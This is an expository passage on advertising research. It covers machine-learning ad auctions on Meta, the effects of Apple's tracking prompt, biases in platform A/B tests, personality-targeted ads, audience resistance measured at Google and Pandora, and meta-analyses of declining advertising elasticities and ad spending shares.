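
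## Targeting by personal data and machine learning

The Google and Facebook experiments randomly assigned who could see an ad. The platform's software then selected which of those people to show it to, through an auction that uses predictions of what each person will do.

### How an ad auction works

Advertisers on Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, begin by choosing a goal, such as clicks or purchases. They also set a budget, describe an audience and supply the ads. They can limit what they will pay for a result, but Jon Loomer (2025), an advertising practitioner, explains that Meta now does most of the bidding automatically.

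When someone scrolls to a spot where an ad could go, the ads aimed at that person compete for it. For each ad, a machine-learning model estimates the chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants. According to Meta's *Bidding overview*, the software combines that chance with the bid to get an "effective bid". A vendor's guide for advertisers, Graphed's *What is Facebook Ad Bidding?*, gives the rough formula:

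total value = bid × estimated chance of the action + ad quality

Ad quality depends partly on how people have reacted to the ad so far. The ad with the highest total value wins.

Suppose three shops want to reach a woman who owns a dog. The figures are invented.

| Advertiser | Bid per purchase | Chance that she buys | Bid × chance | Ad quality | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture shop | $40 | 0.1% | 4.0 cents | +0.5 cents | 4.5 cents |
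| Phone-case seller | $7 | 0.9% | 6.3 cents | −0.5 cents | 5.8 cents |
| Dog-toy shop | $12 | 0.5% | 6.0 cents | +0.5 cents | 6.5 cents |

The dog-toy shop wins, though it bid less than a third as much as the furniture shop. The phone-case seller would have won if only the bid and the estimated chance of a purchase counted, but it loses because many people have hidden its ads. If each shop paid its full bid for every purchase, 1,000 showings to people like this woman would earn the platform $60 from the dog-toy shop and $40 from the furniture shop, so the platform has a good reason to prefer the dog-toy shop. For a man without a dog, the estimated chance of buying a dog toy might be 0.02%. The shop's total value would then be 0.74 cents, and it would lose.

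The outcome then goes back to the model as training data. Many sellers put a pixel, a small piece of code, on their websites to report each purchase to Meta. If the woman buys the toy, the estimated chance rises a little for people who resemble her. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025), four of whose five authors work for Meta, describes how the company's software compares people. It condenses what it knows about each user, such as the pages they have liked and the ads they have clicked, into a list of 72 numbers. According to EMARKETER's *Meta expands use of off-site data to personalize feeds*, Meta has also begun to use purchases on other companies' sites, called off-platform data, to choose what people see in their feeds and to inform its AI's responses.

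### Likely buyers and persuadable buyers

The model predicts conversions, whether or not the ad causes them. Suppose a sports shop bids $20 per purchase. A regular customer has a 5.0% chance of buying this week without the ad and 5.1% with it. A newcomer has a 0.5% chance without the ad and 1.0% with it. In the auction, the shop's bid is worth $1.02 for the regular and 20 cents for the newcomer. The shop therefore bids more to reach the regular, even though the ad raises the newcomer's chance of buying by five times as much.

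Training can make this worse. Regulars who were shown the ad often bought, so the model's estimates rise for them and for people like them, and they see more of the shop's ads. The shop sees its cost per recorded purchase fall and raises its budget.

*Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) works through a similar case, in which the ad has a smaller effect on the people it reaches than it would have on the whole audience.

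Retargeting means showing ads to people who have already visited the seller's site. In *Estimating the Value of Retargeting in the Online Advertising Market*, Fang and Kawaguchi found that one company's automated bids in Google's Chrome browser were more than 60% lower for people who were not being retargeted. The higher bids for recent visitors could mean that ads bring them back, or only that most of them would have returned anyway.

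A platform could train a model to predict the effect of the ad instead, but it would have to withhold ads at random from many people and collect far more data. If keen shoppers buy 5% of the time and other people 0.5%, the sample-size formula for online tests gives about 200 people of each type as enough to tell the two apart. By the same formula, the platform needs almost 90,000 people in each of two groups to detect that an ad raises the chance of buying from 0.5% to 0.6%.

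### What purchase data add

*Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether taking away the software's purchase data reduces the sales that ads cause. If the software only found people who were going to buy anyway, removing the data would not reduce those sales. The study covered more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram, all of which had been asking Meta to find buyers, using purchases recorded on their own sites. For a small part of the traffic, the researchers switched the same campaigns to finding people likely to click, which requires only data from Meta's own apps. Under both settings, they withheld the ads from a random group to measure how many extra customers the ads brought in.

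The median cost of an extra customer was $38.16 with the purchase data and would have been $49.93 without it, 31% more. At those costs, $1,000 of advertising brought in about 26 extra customers with the data and would have brought in about 20 without it. Small advertisers would have lost more than large ones.

The sample is unusually good. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers* (2023), a set of slides on the same experiment, reports that Meta notified nearly all the relevant advertisers in 31 languages and that 94% did not opt out, whereas Google's display-ad experiments had covered only volunteers. In an earlier estimate given in the slides, the weakest tenth of advertisers gained fewer than five extra customers per $1,000, and the strongest tenth gained about 190 or more. Without the data, it cost 16% more to win customers who were still buying six months later, which suggests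 that the extra purchases were not just ones people soon regretted.

The experiment shows that targeting likely buyers wins more extra customers than targeting likely clickers. Likely clickers are a weak comparison, since many people who click on ads never buy. The experiment does not show how either method compares with a system that predicts the effect of the ad. The researchers also changed only the outcome the model predicted and kept its other information about each person, so the 31% measures the value of knowing who bought, not the value of personal data as a whole. Ad prices might also change if every advertiser lost the data at once.

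### Apple's tracking prompt

Apple's privacy change of April 2021 gave researchers a test outside Meta's control. Until then, every iPhone had an advertising identifier that apps could read by default. If someone saw a shoe ad on Instagram and bought the shoes in the seller's app, the seller could send the identifier to Meta, which matched the purchase to the ad. After the change, each app had to ask permission to track people across other companies' apps and websites. According to press reports and analytics firms, about 80% to 85% of people who saw the question refused. Meta then had to estimate many of the purchases it could no longer see.

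*Evaluating The Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2024) compared campaigns by the same advertisers before and after the change. Click-through rates on campaigns that relied on data about off-platform purchases fell by 37% relative to campaigns that aimed only at clicks. This suggests the software had become worse at finding interested people.

The effect on revenue is harder to estimate. *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2025) compares sellers that depended heavily on Meta's ads with sellers that depended on them less. The 2024 draft put the loss of revenue at 39%, but the final version gives a range of 8% to 40% depending on the method. Small sellers bore most of the loss. They got about 60% of their traffic from Meta's ads, compared with about 30% for large firms, according to UCLA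 Anderson Review's *Barred From Stalking Us Across the Internet, Returns for Some Advertisers Plummet*. Most of the lost revenue was from new customers, and an early draft by Aridor and Che (2024) estimated that the more dependent sellers received 26% fewer orders from them.

The low end of the revenue range is the safer estimate. Apple introduced its prompt while pandemic restrictions were easing in the United States, so small online brands that had grown quickly through Facebook ads may also have lost customers to physical shops. The comparison would count those losses as an effect of the prompt. Some of the lost sales may also have moved to other firms without reducing total buying.

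Aridor and colleagues think the Meta experiment probably overstates the harm from Apple's change, because Meta kept using its remaining data to find buyers. *Privacy Interventions and Publishers' Revenues* (2026) points out that studies of partial restrictions also leave much of the market open to tracking, so they can't show how the industry would adapt if tracking ended for everyone. Advertisers did adapt somewhat, moving about five percentage points of their spending to Google, which can follow people across its own search engine, maps and video site. *Digital Advertising and Market Structure*, which uses data on all American advertisers on Meta, found that firms also spent less on advertising when it became less effective. Better data can therefore increase advertising's total influence both by making each ad work better and by leading firms to buy more ads.

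### Divergent delivery

Because the software chooses an audience for each ad, it also interferes with tests that compare ads. In an example from Braun and Schwartz, a landscaper tests an ad about beautiful gardens against one about saving water. The platform first splits the landscaper's audience at random, so each person can see only one ad. Within each half, the auction then picks the people most likely to respond to that half's ad. The water ad goes mostly to people who comment on nature photos, and the garden ad mostly to people interested in crafts and décor. If the water ad gets more replies, it may be the better ad, or nature lovers may be more interested in landscapers.

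The result can favor the wrong ad. In another of their examples, an advertiser compares an ad based on words with one based on numbers, for an audience of "Poets" and "Quants". The table treats the example's invented effects as extra buyers per 1,000 people reached.

| Ad | Effect on Poets | Effect on Quants | Share of Quants among people reached | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 12 | 31 | 42% | 20 |
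| Numbers | 8 | 29 | 74% | 24 |

The words ad works better on both types, but the numbers ad appears to win because the software showed it mostly to Quants, who respond more to any ad. If 57% of the people reached by each ad had been Quants, the words ad would have won 23 to 20. A holdout group for each ad doesn't solve this, because it measures each ad's effect correctly but on a different set of people. The advertiser can't correct for the mix either, because the platform doesn't report which people are Poets.

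Braun and Schwartz came across the problem in 2018 while testing recruitment ads for the City of Detroit. Their 14 ads reached 96,150 Facebook and Instagram users, 50.2% of them women. Women made up 52.2% of the audience for the domestic violence officer ads and 47.4% of the audience for the patrol officer ads. These gaps are small, but gender was one of the few characteristics they could check.

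Burtch and colleagues could compare groups on many more characteristics, including the 72 numbers that Meta uses to describe each user. They expressed each difference between two groups in standard deviations and counted those above 0.2. If ages have a standard deviation of 10 years, that threshold is a two-year difference in average age. Only 0.16% of the differences were that large in 3,204 holdout tests, compared with 22% in 181,890 A/B tests between ads or campaigns. The A/B figure was higher partly because some advertisers had given the two campaigns different audiences or budgets. Among tests with identical audiences, budgets and bids, the share was still 14% when the goal was conversions. It was 5% when the goal was awareness, because the software then tries to reach as many people as possible and is less selective.

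Advertisers can reduce the problem by giving every ad the same broad goal, budget, schedule and placement, using a single image in each, and showing each ad about once per person. Large differences almost disappeared in tests set up this way, but Burtch and colleagues found only 20 past tests that met these conditions.

They argue that divergent delivery usually benefits advertisers, who want to know how an ad will do in real conditions, with the software choosing the audience. This is fair about the audience, but Meta's A/B tests have no group without ads and count only the purchases that Meta can link to an ad. An ad can therefore win because the software showed it to people who would have bought anyway. An advertiser who picks winners this way for years may come to favor such ads and train the model to favor them too.

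*On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* (Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 published studies that used the platforms' testing tools. Most of the studies wrongly presented the tests as randomized experiments and described their findings as causal, and this hardly changed over time.

### Matching ads to personality

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) used field experiments to test whether an ad works better when it suits the viewer's personality. Facebook didn't let advertisers select users by personality, but it did let them select users by the pages they had liked. The researchers had a database linking millions of people's likes to their answers on a 100-question personality test. People who liked the science-fiction series *Stargate* tended to be more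 introverted, and people who liked a page called "Making People Laugh" tended to be more extraverted. The researchers chose ten such pages for each end of a trait and wrote ads to match.

In the first experiment, a British beauty retailer showed ads designed for introverts and ads designed for extraverts to both introverted and extraverted women. The second experiment promoted a crossword app to people high or low in openness, a preference for novelty over convention. In the third, a game company advertised to its usual audience, people who liked similar games. They were mostly introverts, so the researchers replaced "Ready? FIRE!" in the ad with "Phew! Hard day?"

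| Product | People reached | Purchases or installs per 100,000, matching ad | Purchases or installs per 100,000, other ad | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | 3,129,993 | 15 | 10 | 1.54 (1.25–1.90) |
| Crossword app | 84,176 | 661 | 507 | 1.31 (1.09–1.58) |
| Puzzle game | 534,250 | 374 | 324 | 1.15 (1.05–1.27) |

In the beauty campaign, matching ads sold about 50% more, which was only five more purchases per 100,000 women reached. Matching made no difference to clicks in that campaign. In the crossword campaign, nearly all of the gain in installs came from people low in openness. None of the experiments had a group that saw no ads, so the number of purchases the ads caused is unknown. Press reports at the time alleged that a 2016 American presidential campaign had used psychological profiles of millions of people to keep some of them from voting.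 Matz and colleagues mentioned the story but called its truth uncertain.

In 2018 Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that Facebook had not shown the ads at random. They argued that its software may have shown the matching ads to people who were more likely to respond, so the difference may have come from the audience rather than the wording. In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues agreed that such software could threaten field studies in general but thought it highly unlikely to explain their pattern of results.

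The pattern of results is some evidence that matching ads to personality works. In the beauty campaign, the introverts' ad did better among introverts and the extraverts' ad did better among extraverts, so a general preference for one ad cannot explain the result. But software that looks for the best audience for each ad could produce the same pattern. The reach figures for the crossword app are also somewhat suspicious. Among people low in openness, where matching seemed to help most, the matching ad reached 18,210 people and the other ad only 8,926. Uneven delivery would look like this, though unequal numbers do not prove that the two ads reached different kinds of people. Matching probably helped somewhat, but the published ratios are probably too high.

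Newer evidence comes from experiments in which people rate ads. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, published in early 2025, used British political ads from Facebook, which a language model scored for their appeal to people high or low in openness. Participants rated ads that matched their personality as more persuasive, even when warned about the targeting. The researchers chose who saw which ads, so ad-delivery software could not distort the result. But they measured how persuasive people said the ads were, and a small gain in such ratings may not lead to more sales.

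No study since 2024 seems to have directly compared targeting by personality or a detailed psychological profile with targeting by past behaviour. The puzzle-game experiment comes closest, but it varied only the wording of ads shown to an audience chosen by behaviour. A proper comparison would randomly assign people to ads targeted by past purchases, ads targeted by personality, or no ads, and then count the purchases in each group.

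Past behaviour is probably a better guide than personality scores for choosing whom to reach. The scores were computed from likes, so they contain nothing about a person that the likes don't. A model that has the likes, the purchases and enough examples to learn from can already find any pattern the score would reveal. The score may still help a new seller with few purchases to learn from, or a copywriter, who can do more with the word "introvert" than with a list of 72 numbers. Until recently, writing a separate ad for each kind of person cost too much for most sellers, but AI systems that write ads are removing that limit.

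## Experiments on how audiences learn to resist

Buyers learn to resist ads, even when sellers can afford a separate ad for each kind of buyer. Bauer made this point in 1958 but gave no figures. Researchers have since measured resistance in two main ways. Psychologists have taught people to recognize a persuasive trick and then tried it on them. Large websites have varied the number or quality of ads people see and recorded what they did months later.

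### Recognizing a tactic

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, complained that theories of persuasion ignored what audiences know about persuaders. They used the term persuasion knowledge for people's beliefs about what persuaders want, which tactics they use and how to deal with them. Suppose a car salesman mentions that another customer is interested. A first-time buyer may take this as information about the car, while someone who has heard the line before sees that the salesman wants to hurry the sale. This is the change-of-meaning principle: people respond to an action differently once they recognize it as a tactic. Their response isn't always hostile, since they may think the tactic fair or skillful. Chen Xing's *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)* calls the consumers in this model "moving targets" because they keep learning as marketers introduce new tactics.

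Williams, Fitzsimons and Block (2004), in *When Consumers Do Not Recognize “Benign” Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts*, tested the principle on a tactic that few people suspect. Asking people whether they intend to do something they view favorably can make them more likely to do it. In an experiment Sherman published in 1980, 31% of people who had first predicted whether they would volunteer three hours to the American Cancer Society later agreed to do so, compared with 4% of people who had not made a prediction.

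Williams and colleagues put such questions to marketing students. To make some of the students suspicious, the researchers printed the name of a self-interested sponsor under the question, such as the invented Association of Dental Products Manufacturers. In another experiment, the suspicious group first read a research summary explaining that these questions change behaviour.

| What the students did | Not asked | Asked | Asked, with reason to be suspicious |
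|---|---|---|---|
| Times they ate fatty food in the next week, by their own report | 4.3 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Times they flossed in the next week, by their own report | 6.4 | 10.0 | 1.8 |
| Chose cookies over rice cakes | 83% | 37% | 78% |
| Chose cookies over rice cakes, while distracted | 74% | 44% | 40% |
| Asked for information about a volunteer teaching programme | 11% | 34% | 13% |

In most rows, suspicion removed more than half of the effect. But the groups were small. In the last row, the drop from 34% to 13% is the difference between 12 of 35 students and 5 of 38, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 40 percentage points. It is also hard to believe that a sponsor's name in small print cut flossing by almost three quarters. Some students may have reported what they thought they should have done.

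In a pretest, students distracted by having to count blinks could pick the sponsor's name from a list almost as often as the others, 79% against 86%. They had noticed who was asking but made no use of it. People encounter most advertising while doing something else, so much of what they know about persuasion may go unused, as Krugman's account of trivial television commercials suggests.

Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002), in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, taught students to tell ads that feature a genuine expert from ads in which someone merely poses as one. Afterwards, the ads with fake experts persuaded the students less, and the ads with real experts persuaded them more. In a second experiment, the training still worked a few days later, outside the laboratory, on ads the students had not seen before. In a third, the lesson worked best when the researchers used students'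 own earlier answers to show them that a fake expert had fooled them. Students who were only told that they were vulnerable could still assume that the danger was to other people.

A few days is a short test of protection that people would need for years. Some warnings also fail. The warning that failed in the 2025 experiment with political ads told people that someone had picked the ad to suit them but didn't point out anything wrong with it, whereas Sagarin's students learned to look for a specific defect.

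Persuasion knowledge, or people's understanding of how marketers try to influence them, usually makes them cope more actively with persuasion and judge marketers less favourably, but *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis, reports that the findings vary considerably. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues pooled 61 papers on labels that disclose sponsored content. The labels made people more likely to recognize the content as advertising and resist it, and lowered their opinions of the brand. Most of this work measures attitudes, so it provides little evidence about lost sales.

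### Learning to ignore ads on Google

Google's search-ads group studied lasting changes in how readily people click on ads, a less deliberate response that it calls ads blindness and sightedness. These changes are hard to separate from the immediate effect of changing the page. If Google shows a group four ads where it used to show two, clicks change at once. Clicks also vary with the season and with Google's other updates. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, found that these fluctuations could swamp the slow effect of learning and that no statistical model could reliably remove them.

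One way to measure how past ads affect clicking is to end an experiment by showing both groups the same page. For about three months, one group sees four ads and the other sees two, and then both see two. Any remaining difference in clicking must come from what the groups saw before.

That method gives no answer until the treatment is over, so they added a second one. Each day the software draws a new random set of people from those who normally see two ads, and shows them four for that day only. It compares them with the group that sees four every day. Both groups have the same kind of page in front of them, but only one is used to it. If 100 in 1,000 of the newcomers click and only 90 in 1,000 of the regulars do, the extra ads have taught the regulars to click 10% less. (These figures are invented.)

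Tracked this way, each group's willingness to click drifted towards a new stable level. The drift roughly followed an exponential curve:

change after t days = L × (1 − e^(−βt))

Here L is the eventual change and β is the speed of learning, which was about the same for all ten system changes plotted. If half of the change happens in the first month, seven eighths of it will happen within a three-month study.

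Willingness to click could also rise. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that it depended on the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked earlier, judged by how relevant the ads were and how good the pages behind them were. People learned to look away after poor ads and began looking again after good ones. Google rewrote its auction formula in 2011 to count the long-run effect of showing an ad, and over two years it cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half, with good results for the business as well.

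The study may be flawed because Google tracked users by their browser cookies, and people who keep the same cookie for months may not be typical. Hohnhold and colleagues reply, reasonably, that a bias from cookies would be unlikely to match the quality of the ads so closely. A more important limit is that they measured clicks, so the results don't show whether people who clicked less also bought less.

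Google had a reason to act on these findings because it owns the page. An advertiser whose misleading ad teaches people to ignore ads bears only a small part of the harm, and the rest falls on the other advertisers. Thousands of sellers who each optimize their own ads may therefore wear out an audience, though none of them would have chosen to. Platforms have to set the limit, but they are also tempted to overuse the audience's attention. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) varied the density of ads in the feed and describe revenue and engagement as often conflicting.

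### More ads, fewer listeners on Pandora

People can also resist ads by leaving. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest published test of this, run by the internet radio service Pandora. From June 2014 to April 2016, Pandora randomly assigned listeners to three, four or six commercial breaks an hour, averaging one, one and a half or two ads each. Each of the nine combinations had about 1.8 million listeners, and another 18 million kept the usual schedule. Because Pandora could not always sell every slot and changed only its mobile app, the groups actually heard between 2.7 and 5.0 ads an hour.

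In the final month, each additional ad per hour reduced listening by 2.08%, give or take 0.23 points. Only about a fifth of the loss came from shorter listening on the days people tuned in. The rest was split roughly equally between people listening on fewer days and people who stopped listening altogether. The total number of ads mattered far more than how Pandora grouped them, though listeners slightly preferred short, frequent breaks. More ads also led more people to buy the $4.99-a-month ad-free subscription.

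The response kept growing for 12 to 15 months, and a one-month experiment would have found only a third of it. A second Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users over 18 months, also found that listening took over a year to settle, according to *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*.

The response was also weak. The group with the most ads heard 38% more of them per hour than listeners on the usual schedule and listened about 3% less, so it still heard roughly a third more advertising in total. Television studies without random assignment had suggested that audiences were far more sensitive to ads. A 2008 study by Wilbur implied that cutting ad time by 10% could enlarge the audience by 25%, while the Pandora figures imply a gain of about 0.7%. Television viewers can change channels in a second, which may explain part of the gap, but Goli and colleagues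 also found that non-random methods exaggerated the effect in Pandora's own data.

Companies can also use people's avoidance of ads to increase revenue. The second experiment used machine learning to predict how different users respond to more ads. Goli and colleagues report that Pandora could earn more from subscriptions without losing advertising profit by moving ads from some listeners to others, though this might leave listeners worse off.

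### Wear-out

Wear-out is the decline in an ad's effect as the same people keep seeing it, usually after a period in which repetition helps. In a 2015 meta-analysis of laboratory studies, Schmidt and Eisend found that attitudes to a brand peaked at about ten exposures, while people's memory of the ad was still improving at the eighth. The decline Starch measured in toilet-soap ads suggests that a whole style of ad can also wear out.

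A new ad should restore the effect if people are bored with the old one, but not if they have stopped looking at the place where ads appear. Google's results are evidence of the second problem. Searchers see different ads for different searches, so boredom with a particular ad can hardly explain their falling clicks, and clicks recovered when the ads were more useful. Pandora's results are less clear because, although its contracts capped how often a listener heard the same ad, the groups with more ads probably still heard more repeats. People left as the number of ads rose, but the experiment cannot show whether they were tired of particular ads or of advertising in general. To find out, a firm would have to hold the number of ads constant and vary only how many different ones people hear.

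### Old tactics and new ones

A faster optimizer can stay ahead of buyers' resistance only if learning about one tactic gives them little protection against the next. Suppose each new tactic works until buyers recognize it. The average number of working tactics is then the rate of discovery multiplied by the average time a tactic lasts. A seller who finds one tactic a year, each lasting six months, has half a working tactic on average. A seller who finds one a month has six if each still lasts six months, but only about half a tactic if buyers learn to recognize each one in two weeks.

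Sagarin's students resisted fake experts in ads they had never seen, so rewording an old trick probably doesn't undo what people have learned about it. Most A/B tests compare small variations of this kind. Sagarin's experiment did not test whether a lesson about fake experts also helps against, say, false claims of scarcity. People do seem to learn something general from exposure to advertising. Eisend and Tarrahi (2022), in *How Marketer Actions Influence Persuasion Knowledge*, combined 162 data sets and found that persuasion knowledge rose with advertising spending up to a certain level, then fell. The spending was not randomly assigned, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

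More people learn to ignore ads than to recognize their tricks, because ignoring an ad takes no understanding of how it works. *Text Advertising Blindness* describes how web users ignore anything that resembles a banner ad, including large and conspicuous items. This habit fails when ads no longer look like ads. Nielsen (2007), a web usability specialist, advised that an ad gets the most looks if it copies the design of the page around it, but warned that going too far misleads users and can backfire. Labels on sponsored content counter this disguise, partly by restoring the visual cue it removed. Hohnhold and colleagues found that the effects of interface changes were much harder to predict than the effects of changing the number or ranking of ads.

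One existing group of Facebook users could show how far resistance carries over to new tactics. Facebook has for years kept some randomly chosen users out of its experiments, and Collis, in *The consumer welfare effects of online ads*, treats them as a nine-year experiment in switching ads off to study how ads affect users' welfare. Facebook could show these people and ordinary users the same ad, built on a tactic new to both. If ordinary users proved harder to persuade, years of exposure would have taught them a resistance that extends to unfamiliar tactics.

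An online test often takes two weeks, but Google's users took months to adjust and Pandora's took more than a year. A seller can therefore adopt a tactic, profit from it and replace it before the audience has finished reacting.

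## Long-run trends in advertising effects, spending and avoidance

If sellers replace worn-out tactics faster than buyers learn to resist new ones, advertising should have become more effective over the decades. Researchers have published estimates of its effect on sales, mostly as elasticities, since about 1960, which is enough evidence to look for a trend.

### Why the average elasticity keeps shrinking

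Short-term advertising elasticities count only sales in the same period as the ads. The first meta-analysis of advertising elasticities, by Assmus, Farley and Lehmann (1984), found a short-term average of 0.22. *New and Enduring Empirical Generalizations on Advertising Elasticity* (Sethuraman, Tellis and Briesch, 2011) averaged 872 estimates from 57 studies and got 0.12, with only 53% of the estimates significantly above zero. *Determinants of Advertising Effectiveness* (Henningsen and colleagues, 2011) got 0.09, and the latest, *Meta-analysis of advertising effectiveness* (Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch, 2025), got 0.0008. The long-term average, which includes later sales, fell from 0.41 in the 1984 meta-analysis to 0.03 in the 2025 one.

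Advertising's effect on sales has fallen far less than published estimates suggest. According to the 1984 figure, 10% more advertising raised sales by 2.2%, compared with 0.008% according to the latest one. Korkames and colleagues applied the older and newer methods to the same 496 short-term and 42 long-term estimates and found that most of the fall came from the change in methods.

| Method | Short-term elasticity | Long-term elasticity |
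|---|---|---|
| Simple average, as in earlier meta-analyses | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Average that gives precise estimates somewhat more weight | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Average that gives precise estimates much more weight | 0.004 | 0.05 |
| The same, corrected for publication selection bias | 0.0008 | 0.03 |

Publication selection bias arises because nearly everyone in marketing expects advertising to raise sales. A researcher who gets a negative or insignificant estimate may suspect a mistake and try another analysis, and a journal may reject the paper. Suppose the true elasticity is 0.02 and researchers report only estimates at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. Among studies with a standard error of 0.01, about half meet that threshold, and the reported estimates average 0.028. Among studies with a standard error of 0.10, only about four in 100 do, all by luck, and the reported estimates average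 0.24. If the literature contains equal numbers of both kinds, its simple average is 0.13, more than six times the true value.

The correction uses the fact that selection inflates imprecise studies most. It fits a line to all the estimates:

estimated elasticity = b₀ + b₁ × standard error

Here b₀ is the elasticity that a study with no sampling error would find, and b₁ measures how steeply the estimates rise as studies become less precise. Korkames and colleagues found a b₁ of 1.90 for short-term elasticities. That is not far from the worst case, in which advertising has no effect and researchers publish only significant positive results, which would give a b₁ of 2.34.

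The correction can be too strong. In the example above, the line through the two groups of studies gives a b₀ of 0.005, only a quarter of the true elasticity. Replacing the standard error with its square gives 0.026, which is much closer. Korkames and colleagues consider the squared version better when there is evidence of a real effect, but their averages of 0.0008 and 0.03 are statistically indistinguishable from zero. When they averaged only the studies with at least 80% power, they got 0.02 for the short term and 0.05 for the long term. Those figures are close to Shapiro and colleagues' estimate of 0.023 for 288 television advertisers and the 0.05 from the split-cable tests, so 0.02 to 0.05 is probably a better guide than 0.0008.

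Imprecise studies might also find larger elasticities for reasons other than selective reporting. Studies of yearly data, for example, have fewer observations and capture more of the delayed effect of ads. Korkames and colleagues therefore ran a test that ignores the link between precision and elasticity and looks only for an excess of statistically significant results. They found an excess in every group of studies they examined. Unpublished papers reported slightly higher elasticities than published ones, so much of the selection probably happens before a paper reaches a journal.

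Korkames and colleagues suggest that elasticities may be small because mature brands already advertise about as much as they should. This explains less than it seems to. At the most profitable budget, the last dollar of advertising brings in exactly a dollar of margin, which means that

advertising ÷ sales = margin × elasticity

A firm that keeps 50 cents of each dollar of sales should spend 1.5% of its sales on advertising if its advertising elasticity is 0.03, but only 0.04% if it is 0.0008. Many consumer brands spend several percent. Either their elasticities are higher than the corrected averages or they are overspending, as Shapiro and colleagues concluded most television brands were. These estimates describe small changes to a normal budget, so they can't show what would happen if a brand stopped advertising.

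### Whether the effect has risen or fallen

Better methods could be hiding a real trend in either direction. A working paper by Sethuraman and colleagues described the average advertising elasticity as "relatively stable over the last four decades", from 1964 to 2004, but the published version reports a decline, according to Korkames and colleagues. The working paper covers 57 studies and the published article 56, so the difference probably comes from the analysis rather than new evidence. Neither version corrected for publication selection bias, which could also produce an apparent decline. Supermarket scanners gave later researchers far more data, so selection would have inflated their estimates less.

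Korkames and colleagues conclude that advertising has become more effective. They estimate that the elasticities in the original studies have risen by 0.00004 a year, which they say may add up to 0.02 over 50 years. But 50 times 0.00004 is 0.002, a tenth of that. Their tables list a variable called "Time Trend", which indicates only whether a study's own model allowed for a trend and contains no dates.

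They also argue that internet advertising, the newest medium, has the highest elasticity. In their main sample, the advantage of internet ads is 0.07, 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the model, and in the model where it is 0.01, television's advantage is 0.09. In a larger sample of 1,096 estimates from 93 papers, the internet figure falls to 0.003, with a standard error of 0.008, and it drops out of the two simpler models altogether. Most of these studies also rely on past records of sales and spending, the kind of data that made eBay's search ads look profitable.

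The best evidence that advertising's effects have grown comes from split-cable television tests, which used the same method for decades and whose results improved after the mid-1990s. But that series ends in 2008, before most of the growth in online testing and targeting.

Even a reliable trend in elasticity would not show whether each ad had become more persuasive. Suppose a brand's elasticity is 0.03 and the average person sees 100 of its ads a year. One more ad is 1% more advertising, so it raises sales by 0.03%. If the brand later shows each person 200 ads a year at the same elasticity, one more ad is only 0.5% more advertising and raises sales by 0.015%. So if people see more ads over time, a constant elasticity means that each additional ad has less effect, and a falling elasticity means that its effect has shrunk even more.

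Elasticities for single brands also include customers won from rivals. In the larger sample, elasticities for whole product categories were 0.003 to 0.01 lower than those for single brands, depending on the model. This is consistent with rival ads cancelling each other out, although the difference is clearly significant in only two of the three models.

### Advertising's share of the economy

How much firms spend on advertising indicates how well they think it works. The formula for the most profitable budget implies that if ads became more effective and margins stayed the same, firms would spend a larger share of their sales on ads. Advertising spending should then grow faster than the economy.

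Advertising's share of the US economy has not risen over the long run. Silk and Berndt (2020), in *Aggregate Advertising Expenditure in the U.S. Economy*, cite work from the 1950s that put advertising at more than 4% of national income in the 1920s, 1.5% in 1945 and just under 3% in 1957. National income is smaller than gross domestic product (GDP), so these percentages are somewhat higher than they would be as shares of GDP. A table published by Econlib, an online economics library, gives advertising as 2.1% of GDP in 1940, 1.9% in 1970 and 2.5% in 2000. Silk and Berndt put the 2000 peak slightly lower, at 2.3% to 2.4%. The share then fell below 2% while online tests and targeted ads were spreading.

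Spending could have declined without ads becoming less effective, because better targeting may let a firm reach the same buyers on a smaller budget. The figures also depend on what counts as advertising and how spending is measured. For decades the usual source was a series from the ad agency McCann-Erickson, which included direct mail and the Yellow Pages and relied on list prices, although large buyers got discounts. In 2009 the agency's parent company replaced that series with one based on media companies' revenue. Tax returns are a third source, but they leave out unincorporated businesses, and companies decide what to report as advertising. These differences help explain why a 2014 news article reported that American advertising had always been about 1% of GDP, while a 2019 report put the historical norm at about 2%.

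Advertising's share of the world economy has been rising. WPP Media's *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast* (2026) put advertising revenue for the year, excluding American political ads, at $1.3 trillion, or about 1% of the world economy. Axios' *Ad market reaches its highest share of GDP* (2026) called the share the highest on record and probably above the peak of 2000. But the record began in 1999, and MediaCat's *AI gold rush powering advertising’s growth, says WPP Media* (2026) described the same forecast as the highest share in two decades, so it is unclear whether the share was higher in 2000. In December WPP Media raised its growth forecast for 2026 from 8.9% to 11%, which would again outpace the economy, according to The Media Leader's *Social video to overtake TV amid ‘radical uncertainty’ in global ad market* (2026).

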